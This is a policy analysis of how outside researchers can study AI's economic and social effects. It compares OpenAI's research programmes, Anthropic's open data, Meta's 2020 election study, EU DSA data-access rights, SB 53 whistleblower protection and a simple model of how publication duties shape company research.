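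The public should also be able to see which studies are due. ClinicalTrials.gov has a record of which trials must report but doesn't release it, so the Bennett Institute has to infer this from other data. When a sponsor never declares a trial finished, the US rules sensibly set the deadline from the completion date the sponsor originally expected. Sponsors can still submit results and then cancel the submission before quality checks are complete. The institute's tracker lists those trials separately as overdue, and an AI register should do the same.

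Rules about what a company must register cannot make it study a particular question. Managers who know that every study will become public may approve fewer risky ones, so a register could reduce the amount of research even as it makes the remaining research more trustworthy. The inspectors could also ask for a list of rejected proposals, but staff would soon learn to propose studies in conversation rather than in writing. Outsiders would have to look for subjects on which a company has registered no studies, and either ask the company why or do the research themselves.

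## Access, funding and disclosure rules for independent research

Outside researchers usually need developers' data to study AI's effects, and so far they have mostly relied on developers to share it voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic both share some data and pay for outside research. From January 2027, EU law should give some researchers a right to data about ChatGPT, but not for research on jobs or energy use. Other relevant laws give outsiders even less access.

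### OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange

OpenAI invited outside researchers to help study Codex, an early model that wrote code, in *A research agenda for assessing the economic impacts of code generation models* (2022). On 8 June 2026 it launched a more formal programme for such work, the Economic Research Exchange. The call for proposals (OpenAI, 2026) offered each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. Projects run for two to twelve months, so each would get between $40,000 and $115,000 if OpenAI paid for the assistant throughout.

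OpenAI chooses projects partly by their relevance to its economics team's priorities. Its list of ten questions includes some that are awkward for the company, such as which occupations AI is displacing, who isn't benefiting from it, and whether it concentrates markets. Sun's sources named five subjects that they said Chris Lehane's team had neglected, and three would fit the list. Studies of women or rural users would come under unequal access, and a question about how AI changes students' choices about career preparation would cover the third. The other two are the environment, which isn't on the list, and long-run forecasting, to which a twelve-month project built on current usage data is poorly suited. OpenAI says the list isn't exhaustive, so an applicant could have proposed either subject, but might have scored low on relevance.

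OpenAI promises researchers independence in study design and analysis, but they must share intermediate findings with its economists and coordinate publication through an agreed review. The review covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three grounds are fairly narrow, but "appropriate context" could cover almost anything, because a reviewer can always argue that an unwelcome result needs more context.

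The call does not specify whether OpenAI can block a paper or how long a review may take. The binding terms come later, in a written agreement with each researcher, and any veto would be there. Researchers need to produce only one written output, which can be a memo. A project could therefore meet the requirements by sending a memo to OpenAI's economists and publishing nothing.

In an August update to its launch announcement, OpenAI (2026) listed the first cohort's 14 projects, by 19 researchers. The researchers' earlier work gives a rough idea of their interests, though their projects for OpenAI may be about something else. Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago co-wrote a 2025 study that found almost no effect of AI chatbots on Danish workers' pay or hours. Paul Novosad and Sam Asher have compiled data on hundreds of thousands of Indian villages and towns, which would suit a comparison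 of urban and rural areas. Valentina González-Rostani has studied how automation affects politics. Most of the cohort have university posts and don't depend on OpenAI for their income, so they could embarrass the company by complaining in public if it blocked a paper.

### Money and tools without data

Other OpenAI programmes fund outside work without giving researchers access to the company's records. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), published under global affairs, reports that the company awarded 14 projects a total of $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The projects, chosen from more than 400 applicants, last six months and receive an average of about $71,000 each in cash. OpenAI expects results in 2027.

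Most of this money is for designing policies, so few of the projects could produce unwelcome findings about ChatGPT. The project closest to long-run forecasting is a commission of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, which will write scenarios for low, moderate and high disruption to jobs. The Abundance Institute will study how US states can expand their power supply to meet demand from data centres. This is energy research, but it is about increasing supply, whereas Sun's sources talked about environmental impact. OpenAI also pays for some of the work of Windfall Trust, whose newsletter covers the developers' economic research. The newsletter's readers should know this, though its coverage may be fair.

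The OpenAI Foundation has promised far more. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba commit an initial $250 million, partly for independent measurement of AI's economic effects. They want better public statistics on employment, wages and job changes around the world, comparable to those of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. This could be the most useful of OpenAI's programmes, because economists could use such statistics without asking any developer for permission. The $250 million must also pay for helping displaced workers and testing new ways to share AI's gains, and Siddarth and Zaremba don't say how they will divide it. The Foundation is also not a disinterested funder, because it owns a stake in OpenAI and Zaremba co-founded the company.

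OpenAI will also give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians a year of ChatGPT access roughly equal to a $200-a-month subscription, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*. This is part of a promise to invest more than $250 million in outside science. At the retail price, the subscriptions would be worth $240 million. The offer isn't aimed at people who study AI itself, though it may well speed up chemistry. An economist studying hiring, for example, can't use a free account to see which companies use ChatGPT or what happened to their junior staff.

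Anthropic has released data from its Economic Index since February 2025. The files sort conversations with its model Claude by the kind of work and how much of the task the user delegated. As with OpenAI's Signals, anyone can download them without a proposal, contract or review, so Anthropic can't influence what people conclude. However, Anthropic decides what to measure, and the files don't track the same people over time or record whether they kept their jobs. Researchers therefore have to choose between open data that they can use to answer few questions and richer data that comes with conditions.

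A funder influences research by choosing its subject, even if it never reads a draft. Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* describes the company's third call for outside research, which centred on how "frontier firms" are reshaping work. Scholars who answer such a call can reach any conclusion, but they spend the year on a subject that Microsoft chose.

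### Independence by permission

The best-documented example of a company shaping research without altering its results is a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Facebook (2020) announced it as a partnership with outside academics that would follow principles of independence, transparency and consent. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academics and chose 15 others. Some experiments tested whether deactivating an account or seeing posts in reverse chronological order changed users' political attitudes.

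The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Wagner judged the work rigorous and trustworthy but said that the academics had "independence by permission" and that the project shouldn't be a model for others.

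Meta, by contrast, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Meta also said it had no authority to restrict or tamper with their findings. Wagner largely agrees with Meta about the findings, reporting that the academics had the final say on methods, interpretation and wording, and that Meta could object only on grounds such as privacy or the law.

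Meta had more influence over what the academics could study. Some of them wanted to test whether new features of their own would make users less polarised or better informed, but Meta allowed only changes that needed no new engineering. The academics could therefore study the effects of removing the existing feed, but not whether Meta could have built a better one.

The academics also didn't hold the raw data. Only Meta employees could work with individual users' records, and the academics had decided to take no money from Meta, even as temporary employees. So they checked the code and watched Meta's staff run it. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer questions truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer what they knew. One team of academics asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After the journal *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher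 mentioned that the team could have had a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

Meta also guided the order of the work by recommending that the experiments be finished first. They were the quickest to analyse, which was a good reason to start with them, but Meta's researchers told Wagner that they also expected the experiments to have the smallest effects. The first four of 17 planned papers produced headlines suggesting that Facebook hadn't ruined politics, years before readers could see the rest. Nick Clegg, who then ran Meta's global affairs, issued a statement that went beyond the evidence, according to Wagner and *Science*. Meta had wanted to release it before the papers, and held it back only when Stroud and Tucker objected.

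OpenAI's Exchange improves on this because the visiting researchers or their assistants do the analysis themselves, but it is worse in that they take the company's money. Wagner points out that few researchers outside rich American universities could afford to refuse it. The problem of not knowing what to ask for remains, because OpenAI wants applicants to name the specific data they need, and an economist who has never worked there can only guess what it records.

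### A legal right to data in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines, places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including a duty under Article 40 to give researchers data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a search engine. Hajdari (2026) noted in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it was the first AI chatbot in the group. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

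Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can ask for data that is already publicly accessible on the service. For ChatGPT that is probably very little, since most conversations are private. "Vetted" researchers at universities and similar institutions can also ask for internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, which decides whether to send the company a formal request.

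Applicants' research must concern risks in the EU that the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) list, including illegal content, discrimination, and negative effects on elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing. The list does not include jobs, inequality or energy use. A researcher who suspected that ChatGPT steers women towards lower-paid careers could argue that this is discrimination, but one who wanted to know whether law firms hire fewer juniors would have no obvious ground for an application. The right of access therefore covers only part of societal-impact research, and only one or two of the subjects that OpenAI allegedly dropped.

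It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the right covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, wrote that the decision applies to ChatGPT's information retrieval but not to its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, found no such separation in the decision, though they agreed that the status of the chat function is unsettled. OpenAI counts 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search, but many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggested that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. That argument could determine whether the right covers conversations such as a teenager telling ChatGPT about being lonely, which probably don't involve a web search.

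The Irish regulator would probably handle applications, since it supervises most of the large services. Its assessment can take up to 80 working days, or longer if needed, so if someone applied at the start of January 2027, the request might not reach OpenAI until late April. Under Irish law, as set out in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), a company must then provide the data. But it can first ask for changes, go to mediation or appeal, according to the law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

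Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since October 2025, but the results so far are discouraging. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no applicant had obtained data by then. In September 2026, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators still hadn't approved any applications, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote the same month that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using its access as a vetted researcher to study Google's AI summaries. These accounts conflict unless AlgorithmWatch had only applied for access.

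The companies are also supposed to publish catalogues of the data they hold, which would help with the problem the academics had at Meta. Weller found the existing catalogues superficial. Researchers have also asked for the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. These results could be especially valuable for ChatGPT, because OpenAI may already have run the experiment an outside researcher wants.

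The table compares this route with the two that depend on a company's permission.

| | Meta's 2020 study | OpenAI's Exchange | DSA access to internal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what goes ahead | Academics, within Meta's limits | OpenAI | A national regulator |
| Does the company pay the researchers? | No | Yes | No |
| Who works with the data | Meta's staff, with academics checking | The researcher or an assistant | The researcher |
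| Company's role in publication | Privacy and legal objections | Review, including for "context" | No general right of approval |

### Energy records, whistleblowers and layoffs

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's energy consumption, which they can estimate from the computing power used if they don't know it. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but developers have to show the record only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only on request. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The rule therefore gives outsiders no direct access to these records, although a regulator could check whether a company's public claims match them.

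California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at frontier developers. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have good reason to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An economist who revealed a withheld study of hiring would get no protection from SB 53, even if the lost wages came to far more than $1 billion. Other Californian law protects employees who report illegal acts, but withholding a study usually isn't illegal.

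US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025, but it remains a proposal. It would require large employers and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had left unfilled for the same reason. The department would publish the totals. New York State has asked a narrower question about automation on its layoff notices since 2025.

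This proposal clearly covers societal-impact research, and it collects information from AI developers' customers instead of the developers themselves. But a company that cuts 200 jobs after buying AI software, losing a client and moving an office has to decide which of the three caused the cuts. If it expects bad publicity for blaming AI, it can blame the loss of the client. Totals of job cuts attributed to AI would therefore be more useful for comparing trends between industries than as an exact count, and they wouldn't show why a company stopped hiring.

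| Rule | Status | Societal-impact research it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40 | Applies to ChatGPT from January 2027 | Wellbeing, discrimination and elections, but not jobs or energy |
| EU AI Act, energy records | In force | Energy, for regulators only |
| California's SB 53, whistleblowers | In force | None, only severe risks and breaches of the law itself |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Proposed | Jobs, as reported by employers |

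### How a duty to publish can prevent research

None of these rules would require OpenAI to publish whatever its economists find. A general duty to publish could discourage companies from doing research that might produce bad news, even though it seems the obvious answer to the complaint about withheld results.

Suppose a company is considering a study of whether its chatbot harms lonely users. The study is worth 3 to the company, in any unit, because the results would help improve the product. There is an even chance that it finds harm, and releasing that finding would cost the company 10 in lost customers, lawsuits and hearings:

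> Expected value = 3 − (0.5 × 10) = −2

A company that must publish its results won't do the study. If it may keep bad results private, the study is worth the full 3 and goes ahead. The public might not hear about the harm in either case, but a company that has done the study knows about the harm and may quietly fix it. The duty to publish could therefore leave lonely users worse off.

The study would become worthwhile if the chance of bad news were below 30%, or if the loss from releasing it were below 6. The calculation also ignores the benefit of good news. If a reassuring result were worth an extra 4 to the company, the expected value would rise by 2 and the study would break even. A duty to publish increases this benefit, because people have more reason to believe a company's good news if they know it would have had to release bad news too.

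The same incentives favour weak studies. The example assumes that the study always detects harm if there is any. A smaller study that detects existing harm only 40% of the time has a 20% chance of an alarming finding, so its value is 3 − 2 = 1, as long as the company still learns enough from it. A company with a duty to publish might do the smaller study and truthfully report that it found no harm.

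Nobody knows how often companies reason like this, because they don't publish lists of studies they decided against. Drug companies kept running trials after publication rules became stricter. That is only partly reassuring, because they need trials to get a drug approved, while an AI developer can sell a chatbot without studying its effect on users' loneliness.

### Testing the remedies

Regulators could require the study as well as its publication. In the example, a fine of more than 2 for not doing the study would make doing it the cheaper choice. The DSA already contains such a duty. In *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) lists the new obligations for ChatGPT, which include assessing the systemic risks it creates and undergoing yearly independent audits, but she notes that the companies choose their own auditors. A company could still make a required study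 too small to find anything, so the regulator would have to set the question, the main measure and the minimum sample. That is practical for a few important questions, such as the effect of heavy use on teenagers, but not for everything an economist might want to know.

Giving outsiders access to data changes the company's incentives without dictating what it studies. Suppose there is an even chance that a harm exists, that outsiders would find any real harm with probability q, and that this would also cost the company 10. Doing nothing then has an expected value of −5q, while doing the study and publishing it is still worth −2, so the company does better by looking for itself once q is above 0.4. In practice it would probably start looking at a lower q, since a company that finds a problem first can fix it and announce the problem and the fix together.

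This is a good reason to prefer access over a duty to publish alone, but only if researchers can get the data in practice. According to Weller, no applications for internal data were approved in almost a year, so q under the DSA has been close to zero. The Commission could raise q by insisting on usable data catalogues and by adding employment to the risks that researchers may study, though adding employment would mean changing the law.

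Legal protection would help both outside researchers and employees. Outsiders who test a chatbot by sending it thousands of questions may be breaking its terms of use, and promising not to ban or sue them for honest research would be a small burden for a developer. For employees, a law could extend SB 53's protection to staff who tell a regulator that their company has misled the public about its product's effects on users or workers. However, the risk of leaks also deters companies from doing research. If a withheld result has a 70% chance of getting out, even a company with no duty to publish expects to lose 3.5 from a study that is worth 3. Whistleblower protection therefore works better alongside outside access than by itself.

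Public funding is the only remedy that requires nothing from developers. Humlum's Danish study linked surveys of workers to government records of their pay and hours, so no developer could have stopped it. Governments could pay for similar records elsewhere, and for long-run forecasts, which developers have little commercial reason to publish. But some questions would still require developers' logs.

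Companies could also improve their programmes without any new law. OpenAI, for example, could publish its standard contract for the Exchange, give itself 30 days to point out errors and privacy leaks, and then let researchers publish whether or not it agrees with them. It would lose little if it already intends to let them publish.

### The companies' objections

Privacy is the developers' most serious objection. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and removing names from a conversation doesn't make it anonymous if the user mentions a rare disease and a small town. OpenAI told applicants to the Exchange that it won't share conversation data under any circumstances, a policy many users would agree with.

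However, most research on jobs or inequality doesn't require reading conversations. For its 2025 paper on ChatGPT users, OpenAI used a data clean room, which keeps the data inside a protected environment, and EU regulators can require similar arrangements. When a study does need the text of conversations, as in a study of loneliness, researchers can recruit people who agree to share their own chats. Volunteers may differ from other users, but OpenAI's study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also recruited participants and still produced useful findings.

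Companies also worry that usage data and energy records would reveal trade secrets. Under the DSA, the Commission treats commercial interests as a reason to tighten security, not as an automatic ground for refusing access. That seems about right, especially since usage figures lose much of their commercial value after a year. OpenAI and Anthropic also say that keeping model weights closed prevents misuse. Researchers who want to check how a model works have a strong case for access to its weights, but those who study employment need usage records far more.

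Giving researchers access also costs money. Someone has to prepare the data, check them for privacy and answer researchers' questions, and according to Weller, regulators go through several rounds with each applicant. The cost is small for OpenAI. Grants and assistants for all 14 projects in the Exchange would cost at most $1.6 million, a tiny fraction of the retail value of the accounts it is giving to scientists. The same duties could cripple a start-up with ten staff, which is why the DSA's strictest rules apply only above 45 million monthly users. That threshold makes sense for social media, where the harm mostly falls on users, but it works less well for AI's effects on jobs, because a developer that sells mainly to businesses can affect many people who have never used its product.
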